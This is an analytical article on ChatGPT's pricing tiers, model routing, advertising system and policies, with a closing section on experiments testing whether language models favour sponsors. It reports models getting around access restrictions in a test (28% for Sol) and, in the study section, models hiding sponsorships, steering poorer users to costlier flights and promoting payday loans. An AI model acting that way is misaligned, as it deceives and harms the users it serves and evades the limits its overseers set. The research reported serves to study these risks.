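Paying for an individual plan does not by default keep a user's chats out of AI training. OpenAI may train its models on chats from all its plans for individuals, free or paid, including Go, unless users opt out. It excludes business customers' data by default. Anthropic adopted a similar rule in August 2025, when it asked users of its free, Pro and Max plans to accept new terms with the training setting already turned on. Google also used consumers' Gemini chats for training by default, and in 2025 people who turned this off also lost their saved chat history. All three companies treated individuals differently from organisations, which have lawyers and can switch providers.

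### Automatic routing

A developer can also vary quality from one message to the next. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it added a router, a program that sent each message to either a quick model or a slower reasoning model. The choice depended on how hard the question looked, which tools it needed and whether the user had asked for careful thought. After free users reached their message limit, a smaller "mini" model handled their messages.

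Automatic routing at first led free users to use reasoning models more. Altman wrote that the share of free users who used one on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. But reasoning is expensive, and Wired reported that in December 2025 OpenAI stopped switching Free and Go users to reasoning models automatically. They now have to press the Think button.

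Developers and users have different interests in routing. The developer pays for the better model, and the user sees only one answer and can't compare it with the other model's. At OpenAI's prices, Sol costs 20 times as much per token as Luna, so sending one message in ten to Sol, rather than all of them to Luna, would nearly triple the average price of an answer (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9). A slightly stricter threshold for using Sol would save a lot of money, and few users would notice.

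Paying customers also sometimes get cheaper models. When subscribers to the $200 plan use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro, the version of Astra in chat, ChatGPT switches them to an older model at medium effort. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* also describes a setting for business customers that adds reasoning automatically when a question seems to need it. Individual subscribers on the web choose the reasoning level themselves.

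### Refusing ads in return for fewer messages

According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, free users who turn off ads get fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation or deep research (in which the model searches many sources and writes a report). When they reach the lower message limit, they may see a banner with options to upgrade or turn ads back on. Go subscribers, who pay $8, can't turn off ads. To avoid them, they have to upgrade to Plus or move down to Free and turn ads off there.

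Removing image generation saves substantial computing, but the cut in text messages is harder to explain by cost. Ads brought in about $1.82 a year per free user at the pre-holiday rate, which would buy some 2,400 Luna questions at the prices above, or more than six a day. A light user who refuses ads therefore costs OpenAI very little. But if the ad-free version had the same limits as the version with ads, most people would presumably choose it, and OpenAI would lose the advertising revenue. The lower limit works like the cut in the student's version in Mussa and Rosen's theory, except that people get the better version by viewing ads instead of paying more.

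### Whether free users have frontier access

When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, free users got it the same day as subscribers, with a limit of ten messages every five hours. According to Zenken's *ChatGPT Usage Limits* (2026), the limit was still ten in March 2026, with one message a day to the reasoning version. As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* page listed GPT-5.5 Instant for free users, while Plus subscribers got the same model with higher limits and a reasoning model as well.

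The August 2026 update ended that arrangement by putting free users on Luna and Plus subscribers on Sol. Free users got a better model than before, but the gap in quality between the free and Plus versions widened.

Free users also waited longer for the next generation. OpenAI announced Astra, the largest GPT-6 model, on 3 September 2026 and began giving it to paying users. Free users started getting GPT-6 Luna, the smallest, five weeks later on 8 October, the day after paid plans began moving to Sol in chat, as News Wire's *OpenAI brings GPT-6 to free ChatGPT users in New Zealand* (2026) reported.

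OpenAI trained Luna with methods similar to Astra's, and *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* presents the smaller models as a way to distribute the benefits of the larger one. But according to the same announcement, the most demanding and important projects "still call for Astra's full depth". Free users therefore have a current model, but calling this frontier access overstates what they get. Their access is slightly better in Codex, where they could use the mid-sized GPT-5.6 Terra.

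### Accuracy and safeguards by tier

In OpenAI's August test on financial, medical and legal questions, Luna reduced errors nearly as much as Sol did, compared with GPT-5.5 Instant. The gap was wider on two other sets of prompts in OpenAI's system card, *GPT-5.6* (2026). One set represents ordinary conversations that rely heavily on facts, and the other consists of conversations in which users had flagged a mistake. On both, Luna made roughly 30% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, and Sol made roughly 60% fewer.

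On HealthBench, which scores answers to health questions out of 100, Luna got 53.3 and Sol 55.0. The gap was wider on the version for clinicians, where Luna got 44.1 and Sol 54.0. Versioning could explain the wider gap, since professionals are the most likely to pay, but it could also arise because smaller models tend to do worse on harder work.

OpenAI ran all these tests itself, used an AI model to grade the factual errors, and chose prompts that were likely to cause mistakes. Error rates in everyday use should be much lower, and the ratio between the two models' rates may also differ.

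The safeguards differed much less. Luna and Sol scored 0.932 and 0.934 on difficult prompts about self-harm, where 1 means that no answer broke the rules, and Luna did better than Sol on sexual content and gore. OpenAI also gave both models the same risk category and protections for biology and cybersecurity. It ran the safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, so they don't measure whether the extra reasoning available to subscribers makes answers safer.

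October's free model scored lower than its predecessor on a test of whether it discourages teenagers from becoming emotionally dependent on it. The score fell from 0.927 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.734 for GPT-6 Luna, according to 华尔街见闻's *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's test results. The test uses hard cases, so the score doesn't mean that a quarter of ordinary chats go wrong. But the daily message limit for free users had just been removed, which is a mixed benefit if the model has become worse at discouraging dependence. TNW notes that people are already suing OpenAI over harm to vulnerable users, including minors, that they blame on excessive use.

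Paying for a larger model doesn't always get the user better behaviour. In a test of whether models find ways around restrictions on their access, the larger GPT-6 Sol did so in 28% of cases and the smaller Luna in 15.9%.

### Fair rationing or selling the mission

A defender of the tiers can argue that chips are scarce and that limits ration them sensibly. Most questions don't need Astra. If OpenAI gave it to everyone, the free tier would have to shrink or close, and people who can't pay would lose most. Rich customers face limits too. In September 2026, OpenAI lowered the allowance on new $200 subscriptions without lowering the price, though it attributed the cut to more efficient models. Luna also comes close to Sol on medical, legal and financial questions, where a wrong answer can do the most damage.

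The opposing argument is that price is a poor way to judge who needs a scarce good. A nurse in Lagos with a difficult case may need Sol more than a marketing manager in Chicago does, but OpenAI gives it to whoever pays $20. If advanced AI is the benefit that the mission promises to humanity, people who don't pay get only a lesser version of it. Friar's statement that the mission isn't only for people who can pay is hard to reconcile with a $500 plan whose selling point is speed.

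The defence is more persuasive about the size of the free tier than about what it includes. OpenAI could give every free user a few Sol messages a month. It used to give free users one message a day to its reasoning model, and Google gave its free users five prompts a day to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Doing this would cost OpenAI money, and it would also give a lawyer with an occasional hard question less reason to subscribe. Mussa and Rosen describe the second effect. It's unclear how much that effect influenced OpenAI, but a company focused only on access would have no reason to worry about it.

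Offering unlimited text for free gave users less reason to buy Go, which a seller concerned only with subscriptions would have avoided. This is some evidence in OpenAI's favour, though advertising revenue may also explain the decision.

### Downloadable models

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. The developer pays for training, but whoever runs the model pays for inference, so an extra user costs the developer nothing. This removes the need for message limits or ads. People who run a model on their own machine also keep their chats private.

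Companies that release their models for free have to earn money elsewhere. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in 2024 that Meta could afford to release its Llama models because selling access to AI wasn't its business. Advertising on Meta's social networks paid for the models. Alibaba sells cloud computing to companies that use its Qwen models. Profits from a hedge fund paid for the early work of DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. A few models have public or charitable backing, including Apertus, from two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre, and OLMo, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI.

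A model that is free to download still needs hardware to run it. The smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, needs a computer with about 16 gigabytes of memory, and the larger needs a data-centre chip with 80. Epoch AI estimated that month that a gaming chip costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best of six to twelve months earlier. Someone whose only computer is a cheap phone has to use a model that somebody else hosts, and the host needs subscriptions, ads or a subsidy, like any other chatbot company.

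Developers can also version their models by releasing the weights of some and withholding those of others. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss but not GPT-5, Google publishes the weights of its small Gemma models and sells access to Gemini, and Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model in 2025. A developer that depends on selling its best model has the same reason to withhold the weights as to keep the model from free users.

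Downloadable models probably help free users most indirectly, through competition. Any company can host one and offer it cheaply, so a developer that makes its own free version too weak risks losing users to a host that didn't have to pay for the training. In Mussa and Rosen's model, the seller could withhold half the quality worth providing because the student had no other seller to choose.

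## Advertising in chatbots and the promise of independent answers

Advertising lets OpenAI earn money from people who will never subscribe, but it also gives the company a financial interest in what they talk about. OpenAI promises that ads won't influence ChatGPT's answers, which it calls "answer independence". Whether it can keep this promise depends on how the ad system works and what the company rewards its staff for.

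### From a question to a payment

If someone asks ChatGPT how to feed twelve people at a potluck, the chat model writes the answer and a separate system looks for an ad. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's October account of the process. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent its meaning) to find possible matches. A language model trained for the task then interprets the chat and selects candidate ads. Further checks remove ads that break OpenAI's rules, are meant for a different audience or would exceed the advertiser's budget.

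An auction, not the language model, determines which ad appears and what it costs. Advertisers write a "context hint" of up to 280 characters describing the conversations they want, according to *LLM Ads Explained* (2026). They can't buy exact keywords. The system multiplies each bid by how well the ad fits the conversation, according to Lapis' *What Is LLM Ad Infrastructure?* (2026). Lapis quotes OpenAI as calling this a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction", which normally means that the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up.

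For the potluck, say a grocery service bids $3 a click and its ad has a fit of 0.8, while a furniture shop bids $5 with a fit of 0.4. Multiplying bid by fit gives the grocery service 2.4 and the furniture shop 2.0, so the grocery service wins. It pays $2.50 a click, the bid at which its score would equal the furniture shop's. The furniture shop would have to bid more than $6 to win.

OpenAI recommends that advertisers who set their own bids start with a maximum of $3 to $5 a click. Advertisers can also pay by the view or have the system target likely buyers.

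The ad appears below the answer with a label and a neutral introduction written by a separate model. OpenAI runs its ad services on different models and code from those that produce answers. By default, ChatGPT cannot see the ad below its reply, but users can share an ad with it and ask questions. AI Beat (2026) reported on an outside analysis which found that ads arrive in the same data stream as the text of the answer. This finding concerns how ads are delivered and is not evidence that they affect the text.

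However, the ad system uses the current chat to select ads, including the model's responses when personalization is turned on. A reply that suggests ordering prepared food will presumably attract different ads from one that gives only recipes. So OpenAI's revenue can depend on the model's answers even if ads never influence them.

Advertisers see totals for views, clicks, spending and purchases, but not chats, names or memories. According to OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026), they also send OpenAI information about what people do after clicking, such as buying something or signing up, through a pixel (a small piece of code on the advertiser's website) or a direct data connection.

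A click can still reveal something about the conversation. If an advertiser writes a context hint about first-time parents and gives that ad its own tracking link, it can guess what people who click the link were discussing. OpenAI has promised guardrails against narrow targeting, which should reduce this problem but probably can't remove it.

### Who and what OpenAI excludes

OpenAI keeps ads out of Temporary Chats and its more expensive plans. It also doesn't show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s, which it does partly by predicting age from how people use ChatGPT. Since the launch it has started showing ads to people who are logged out, but only ads suitable for all ages. It has not yet brought personalized ads to the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

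The 20 November version of OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) bars ads from conversations about topics such as weapons, political campaigning and armed conflict. It also bars them when the user seems vulnerable, for example because of grief, loneliness, serious financial hardship or emotional dependence on ChatGPT.

OpenAI has loosened its advertising rules on health since January, when it promised to keep ads away from "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". The current help page refers to "personal health" instead of health. By August the company was accepting some health and finance ads. Southern (2026) counted four changes to the rules since March in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. Approved advertisers in the United States can now promote dietary supplements, medical tests, health insurance and personal loans. OpenAI still refuses ads for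 diet pills, debt settlement, gambling, alcohol, dating and political causes.

These rules require software to make fine distinctions. A passing reference to a sensitive subject doesn't rule out ads, so someone who mentions poor sleep while choosing a mattress will probably see mattress ads, but someone who has barely slept since a parent died shouldn't see any. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights doubts that a language model can reliably tell which of billions of personal questions are sensitive. Advertisers also have a commercial interest in subjects close to the sensitive ones. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) lists WeightWatchers, whose cost per new customer was 15.3% below its benchmark for search ads, among the advertisers with good results.

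### What would break each promise

OpenAI published five principles for advertising in January 2026. They are broad, so it helps to ask what a breach would look like.

| Principle | What OpenAI promises | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Mission alignment | Advertising supports the mission and wider access | OpenAI keeps the ad revenue but cuts what free users get |
| Answer independence | Ads do not influence answers, which OpenAI optimizes for helpfulness | An answer changes because of what an advertiser pays or what OpenAI expects to earn |
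| Conversation privacy | Advertisers don't see chats, and OpenAI never sells them user data | An advertiser obtains a user's messages without the user sending them |
| Choice and control | Users can turn off personalization, clear their ad data and avoid ads | OpenAI uses data that a person has cleared, or leaves no way to avoid ads |
| Long-term value | OpenAI doesn't optimize for time spent, and puts trust and user experience above revenue | Staff keep a change that earns more but serves users worse |

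Anyone with an account could notice if OpenAI removed the option to avoid ads, but a breach of its promise to keep answers independent of ads would be much harder to spot. Outsiders can study the ads, and *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examined who sees them. But outsiders can't see why OpenAI chose one version of a model over another.

In March OpenAI reported that ads had had "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that few people dismissed them. This is mildly reassuring about whether the ads annoy users. It is little evidence that the answers are independent, because people would keep trusting a biased answer if they couldn't detect the bias.

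OpenAI's promise to put users above revenue has looked weaker since Greg Brockman's December memo made revenue the company's main measure. The memo doesn't itself break the promise, because a team could still estimate a project's revenue and drop it because it would harm users. But someone at OpenAI now has to defend giving up revenue when the company judges itself mainly by revenue.

### What a wall between ads and answers can block

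The crudest way for advertising to corrupt an answer is for a company to buy a favourable mention or pay for silence about a rival. OpenAI's separation of ads from answers is a good safeguard against this. Advertisers cannot put text into an answer, and the model that writes it doesn't see their ads. To sell such influence, staff would have to build a connection that OpenAI has repeatedly told the public does not exist.

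Revenue could also shape answers through OpenAI's own training and product decisions, and here separate software is little help. Imagine that the company tests two versions of a chat model that users rate equally. One tends to end its answers by offering to compare products, which leads to longer chats and 3% more ad revenue. If managers choose that version because of the 3%, no advertiser has influenced anything and the two systems have remained separate, but millions of answers are different. OpenAI would have broken its promise to optimize answers for what is most helpful, and nobody outside would know. (Whether models favour sponsors when developers give them a reason to is a question for experiments.)

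OpenAI could address some of this by separating advertising from model development more strictly. It could keep advertising figures away from the people who train and approve chat models, and let an outside auditor check that it does. The auditor could also review how OpenAI selects its models, which would protect users. OpenAI is already developing pilots with two measurement companies, DoubleVerify and IAS, to evaluate whether ads appear in suitable places, but those checks mainly protect advertisers' brands.

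Separating ads from answers cannot stop the product from gradually acquiring a different purpose. In September OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which let people who click an ad chat with an agent sponsored by the business (OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*). According to the Korean news report *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* (최, 2026), OpenAI labels these chats as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier conversation. In October it announced image ads that appear while ChatGPT is making a picture. MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) reported that OpenAI also gained the authority to rewrite advertisers' headlines to make them more relevant.

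All of this is compatible with answer independence, but a user may now get advice from ChatGPT and then continue in a similar-looking chat with a seller's agent. Clear labels matter more when an ad can hold a conversation. OpenAI tells advertisers that people come to ChatGPT to weigh options and make decisions, and in August it said it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with them there.

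OpenAI's revenue goals suggest that this will continue. The company wants $100 billion a year from ads by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). Even if the number of free users doubled to 2.2 billion, OpenAI would need about $45 a year from each of them, 25 times the pre-holiday rate of $1.82. At $4 a click, each user would have to go from about one click every two years to about one a month. OpenAI might achieve that through better matching alone. But many of those users will live in countries where advertisers pay far less than $4 a click, so the company would need more clicks, more ads or more valuable ads.

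However, OpenAI has put quality ahead of advertising at least once, when it feared losing users to competitors. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" and postponed advertising so that staff could concentrate on improving ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*. It will be harder for OpenAI to keep to its principles when a change makes money and users don't notice the harm.

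### What happened to search

Before they founded Google, Sergey Brin and Larry Page warned of the same problem in an appendix to *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998), the paper describing their Stanford prototype. They expected ad-funded search engines to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". When they searched for "cellular phone", their prototype's top result was a study of how phones distract drivers, and they thought a search engine paid by phone companies would have trouble justifying that page to its advertisers. They also warned that subtle bias would be hard to detect, and wanted a transparent search engine in the academic world.

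Google started selling ads in 2000 and kept them separate from its ranked results. Little since then has supported the fear that advertisers would simply buy those rankings. This kind of separation can last for decades in a very profitable company, which is a point in OpenAI's favour.

The bias instead appeared in how search companies labelled ads and how Google treated its own shopping service. In 2013 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wrote to search companies that the features distinguishing ads from ordinary results had become less noticeable. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Keeping outside advertisers from influencing results would not have prevented this, because Google was favouring itself.

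Judge Amit Mehta's 2024 ruling that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search is probably the most useful evidence on incentives. He found that Google had raised the price of text ads without worrying about losing business to rivals. He also cited a 2020 internal study in which Google concluded that it could make its search results significantly worse without losing search revenue. But Mehta considered Google the best search engine available, so advertising had not ruined it. Google's lack of competition may also explain more of these findings than its ads do. OpenAI still has strong competitors, and users who distrust ChatGPT can switch to them.

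In *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, John Battelle (2026), a journalist who wrote a history of Google, said that OpenAI's first ads looked harmless, as Google's had 25 years earlier. He was more concerned that OpenAI had reserved the right to add formats, objectives and ways for businesses to interact with users, which he called a "wide open hole". OpenAI introduced Sponsored Agents seven months later.

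### Anthropic's refusal and OpenAI's defence

Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Claude would stay free of ads. It supports this decision with several claims, and OpenAI accepts more of them than the companies' public dispute suggests.

Anthropic first argues that people tell a chatbot more than they would type into a search box, and that an "appreciable portion" of chats with Claude concern sensitive or deeply personal matters. OpenAI agrees that people are more open with chatbots and uses this as a selling point, telling businesses that people in ChatGPT "share richer context" (OpenAI). It keeps ads out of sensitive chats and uses the context in the rest, which is reasonable if its software can tell them apart.

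Anthropic also argues that an ad-based system could have unpredictable results, because developers don't yet understand well how the goals they set for a model turn into specific behaviour. This is a serious objection to training a model with revenue as a goal, but a weaker one to OpenAI's stated design, in which the chat model has no advertising goal.

Even ads that stay outside the answer give the developer a reason to maximize how long people talk and how often they come back, though the most useful conversation may be a short one. OpenAI says it doesn't optimize for time spent, but the incentive still exists. Anthropic has it too, because most of its revenue comes from customers who pay by usage, and they pay more when Claude writes more.

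Anthropic's last claim is that, historically, advertising incentives tend to expand once a company builds them into its revenue targets, and boundaries that were clear at first become blurred. OpenAI's first ten months of advertising fit this pattern quite well, with wider eligibility for health ads, new formats, ads for logged-out users and a very large target for 2030. None of these changes proves that an answer has become less honest.

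OpenAI defends ads as a way to serve people who can't pay. In the January announcement, Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, wrote that access to advanced AI will determine whether AI "expands opportunity or reinforces the same divides". Ads let OpenAI offer free users more, and anyone who dislikes them can pay or accept lower limits. Someone who can't afford a subscription may well prefer a good assistant with ads to a weaker one without, or to none, and Anthropic's argument doesn't show that this preference is mistaken.

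The dispute became heated when Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials in which actors playing chatbots interrupted personal advice to pitch a product. Altman replied on X that he had laughed, but that the commercials were dishonest because OpenAI would never run ads that way and its users would reject them if it did. OpenAI's principles do forbid what the commercials showed. Altman added that OpenAI had a "differently-shaped problem" from Anthropic's because it had so many free users.

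The best objection to treating Anthropic's pledge as a sacrifice is that forgoing ads would cost the company little. If Claude had 100 million free users and earned $1.82 a year from each, as OpenAI did at the pre-holiday rate, ads would bring in $182 million, or about half a percent of the $33.2 billion that Anthropic took in during the first nine months of 2026. The pledge would cost even less if it helped to sell subscriptions and business contracts to customers who value trust. It is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would do with a billion free users and no way to pay for them. The company has also left itself room to change the policy, promising only to be transparent about its reasons if it needs to "revisit this approach".

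Anthropic's promise not to run ads can be good for users even though it costs the company little, and the low cost makes Anthropic more likely to keep it. But the promise doesn't show how to give a billion people free access without ads.

### How other companies use chatbot advertising

Google and Microsoft put ads into AI answers before OpenAI did. According to *LLM Ads Explained*, both draw these ads from campaigns that advertisers already run, so a company that buys search ads may appear beside an AI answer without planning to. Google's ads appear in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, and in AI Mode, its conversational version of search. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said Google had no plans for ads in the Gemini app. Microsoft has shown ads in its chatbot, now called Copilot, since 2023.

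Meta can profit from its assistant without placing ads in the chat. Since December 2025, it has used people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram in most countries. It excludes topics such as health, religion and political views. The independence of the answers is not at issue here, because the assistant supplies information about the user. Someone who asks Meta AI about hiking may get a neutral answer and see ads for boots the next day.

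Elon Musk took a more direct approach at xAI, telling advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay to appear in suggestions from its chatbot, Grok. He said the ideal time to advertise a solution was when a user was trying to solve that problem. This is close to what Anthropic later mocked, depending on how clearly the product separates paid suggestions from Grok's own.

Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, started selling ads in 2024 and had begun to abandon them by February 2026. Brands could sponsor a follow-up question shown beside an answer, and Perplexity's own system answered it. That reply was independent, but the advertiser had paid to influence what the user asked. Perplexity's executives decided that ads would make people doubt its answers, and that the company needed users to trust those answers enough to pay for them. Perplexity had much less advertising revenue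 to lose than Google or OpenAI.

### A resignation and the regulators

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years at OpenAI, resigned as the ads began in February 2026 and explained why in the New York Times. She accepted that AI is expensive to run and didn't consider advertising immoral, but she was concerned that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had no agenda. She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but doubted that later ones would, because the company was building a business that created strong incentives to override its own rules.

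Hitzig also argued that ads aren't the only alternative to limiting access to the rich. She suggested that companies that profit from using AI to replace labour could pay a surcharge to fund free access, much as telephone companies in the United States contribute to service in rural areas. If a company does sell ads, she proposed that an independent body with real power could oversee how it uses conversations. Her resignation reflects one person's judgement and doesn't show that OpenAI has broken a promise. But the looser health rules and new formats are consistent with the direction of change she predicted.

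US officials had started questioning AI companies before the ads appeared. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Google's parent Alphabet, to explain how they make money from people's engagement with companion chatbots. In January 2026 Senator Ed Markey wrote to OpenAI and other developers about the risk of chatbot ads manipulating users, particularly children.

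The FTC can also act against companies that deceive consumers, which gives OpenAI's principles some legal weight. If OpenAI let advertisers influence answers after telling the public that they don't, it would risk a deception case. But regulators would first have to find the influence, which would probably require internal records or a whistleblower. Deception law is also of little use against changes that OpenAI announces, such as a new ad format or a longer list of permitted advertisers.

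## Experiments on whether models favour sponsors over users

OpenAI places its ads outside ChatGPT's answers. A developer, or a business that builds on its model, could instead tell the model to favour sponsors in the text it writes. Researchers have tested whether models follow such instructions and measured how people respond to the resulting text.

### The flight-booking test

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models the role of assistant on a flight-booking website. For each trial, they picked three airlines at random and named them as sponsors in the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user doesn't see. In one version of the prompt, they asked the model to "prioritize displaying flights" from these airlines. In two others, they asked it to guide customers towards the sponsors or to favour them, and the wording made no significant difference.

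In each trial a customer wants to fly from New York to Mumbai that day, and the model sees two economy flights with similar schedules. The sponsor's flight costs $1,200 to $1,500 and the other costs $500 to $699. For example, the customer might need to travel because a relative's care has fallen through, and a note tells the model that this person works long hours in a warehouse. The options might be Emirates, a sponsor, at $1,350, and EgyptAir at $600. The prompt ends by asking for a suggestion. A reply that favoured the sponsor would recommend Emirates, perhaps for its earlier arrival, while one that favoured the customer would recommend EgyptAir. (This pairing and these replies are illustrations, built from the researchers' list of flights and customers.)

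Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, Qwen3 Next in 70%, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. All of them had the same instructions, so the differences presumably reflect how their developers trained them.

### Richer customers and step-by-step reasoning

On average, the models recommended the sponsor to 64% of customers such as neurosurgeons and senior attorneys, and to 49% of customers such as fast-food workers and single parents. The gap was especially large for Gemini 3 Pro, although the paper's introduction and results section give different figures. These averages don't isolate the effect of wealth, because the richer customers were mostly travelling for pleasure and the poorer ones mostly had family or work emergencies.

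Reasoning before answering widened the gap in sponsored recommendations between richer and poorer customers. It raised the rate for richer customers by 17.5 percentage points. It lowered the rate for poorer customers by 9 points, but the margin of error was 10.5 points, so the true effect could be zero. Claude Opus 4.5 was an exception and never recommended the sponsor to richer customers when it used extended reasoning.

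A follow-up test separated wealth from the reason for travel by telling the model how much money the customer had and what commission the website would earn. Wu and colleagues modelled the log-odds of a sponsored recommendation as

α + β(cₙ − cₛ)/w + γrcₛ

- cₛ and cₙ are the prices of the sponsored and the other flight.
- w is the customer's wealth, and r is the website's commission rate.
- α is the model's baseline tendency to recommend the sponsor, β is its sensitivity to the customer's loss, and γ is its sensitivity to the company's gain.

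An extra $750 is 150% of the wealth of someone with $500, but less than 0.4% of the wealth of someone with $200,000. Most models responded more consistently to this difference than to the commission. It is somewhat reassuring that they weren't simply maximizing the website's income, but steering only rich customers to overpriced flights would still serve the website at those customers' expense. Even when customers could afford only the cheaper flight, the models recommended the expensive one 21% of the time on average.

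### Seven kinds of conflict

Wu and colleagues identified seven ways a sponsor's interests can conflict with a user's. They drew on US advertising rules and the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of cooperative conversation, such as being truthful, relevant and clear. The results below come from the paper's detailed findings, which sometimes differ from its introduction.

| Conflict | Choice that serves the company | Result |
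|---|---|---|
| Two equivalent products, with the sponsored one more expensive | Recommend the sponsored one | 18 of 23 models did this more than half the time |
| The user asks to buy from a company that isn't a sponsor | Bring up the sponsor's product | Grok 4.1 Fast 100%, GPT-5.1 81–94% |
| The user will choose between two products | Use lies or flattery to promote the sponsored one | No false facts found, but Grok 4.1 Fast described the sponsor more positively in 93–97% of cases |
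| The user may distrust a sponsored suggestion | Hide the sponsorship | 65% on average |
| The sponsored product has a flaw | Hide the flaw, here a high price | 21% on average |
| The model can do the task itself | Send the user to a sponsor's service | All models tried to solve the maths problem themselves, but Grok 4.1 Fast also promoted a study service in 47% of replies |
| The sponsor's product is likely to harm the user | Recommend it | At least 60% for every model tested except Claude Opus 4.5 (0–1%) |

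The rates for flattery, hidden sponsorship and hidden prices count only replies that mentioned the sponsored flight. In these replies, Claude Opus 4.5 almost never praised the sponsor's flight above the one the customer had asked for, and it always gave the price. But in at least 95% of them it didn't disclose that the airline was a sponsor, so customers couldn't tell why it had mentioned another flight.

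The harmful product was a payday loan, a short-term and very expensive form of credit. The user was, for example, a few hundred dollars short for rent due in a few days, or unable to afford a brother's insulin. This is the most worrying result because the model was free to refuse. Its instructions were to promote the lenders only when it believed this was "necessary for the user's benefit". On a booking site, by contrast, promoting the site's partners is arguably part of the assistant's job.

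### A replication on twelve models

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated these tests on ten downloadable models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The basic finding held, but the rates were lower. On average, the downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time and the OpenAI models 53%. Rates ranged from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B, and only three of the twelve models recommended it more than half the time.

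All ten downloadable models favoured the sponsor more often when the customer was richer. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased sponsored recommendations by almost 80 points, while raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed them by at most 7 points.

The payday-loan result also held. The two OpenAI models promoted the loans in all 200 trials, and the downloadable models did so in 958 of 1,000. However, the researchers counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan" as promotion, even if the phrase appeared in a warning. They read 30 replies and estimated that this inflated the count by less than 2%, but 30 replies are too few to support such a precise figure.

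Other results changed. When customers asked for a particular airline, GPT-3.5 Turbo brought up the sponsor in 11% of trials, compared with 73–86% in the original study. Maier and colleagues also present their α for this model, 0.81, as a close match to the original 0.86, but the two numbers seem to be on different scales. The original α looks like a probability, because Wu and colleagues give Claude Opus 4.5 an α of zero in a test where it apparently never recommended the sponsor. The replication's 0.81 is in log-odds, equivalent to a probability of 69%.

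Both teams used GPT-4o as the judge to classify replies, and the choice of judge greatly affects the results. For the same replies from the downloadable models, the rate was 47% with GPT-4o, 65% with a second judge and 71% with a third. In an early run, the judge could also read the models' private reasoning, where the word "sponsor" appeared, and it wrongly concluded that the models had told the customer about the sponsorship. Exact percentages in this research are therefore less reliable than large differences between models or conditions.

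Maier and colleagues tested a sentence that any user could add, asking the model to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the downloadable models and from 53.0% to zero for the OpenAI models. The table may not account for most of the drop, since asking the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight without discussing sponsorship cut the rates to 2.4% and 6.5%. The method works best when price is all that matters and the model has the full list of options, and a person who is short of money for rent is unlikely to think of it.

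### Compliance and deployed chatbots

In these tests the researchers told the models to favour sponsors. Many models complied, but this is not evidence that ChatGPT, Claude or any other deployed product favours sponsors. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI shopping advice, points out that in most research on AI product recommendations, researchers write the queries themselves and send them through APIs rather than the products consumers use.

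OpenAI's promise of independent answers depends on the company not instructing its models to favour sponsors, because the models tested often followed such instructions. Many other businesses write their own system prompts for the same models, and their customers have no such promise. Even an instruction to serve the customer may not be enough to protect users. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, most recommended the sponsor less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it more than 90% of the time.

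Developers have since replaced most of these models. The newest in the replication, Qwen3.6, dates from April 2026 and recommended the sponsor in 73% of trials. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) reports a milder result from a small test of GPT-6 Sol. Sol only asked a simulated shopper one question, and a separate system that wasn't given the sponsor's identity then recommended one of two products. When Li told Sol that the platform would benefit from one product but that Sol should remain helpful, none of the 40 recommendations changed.

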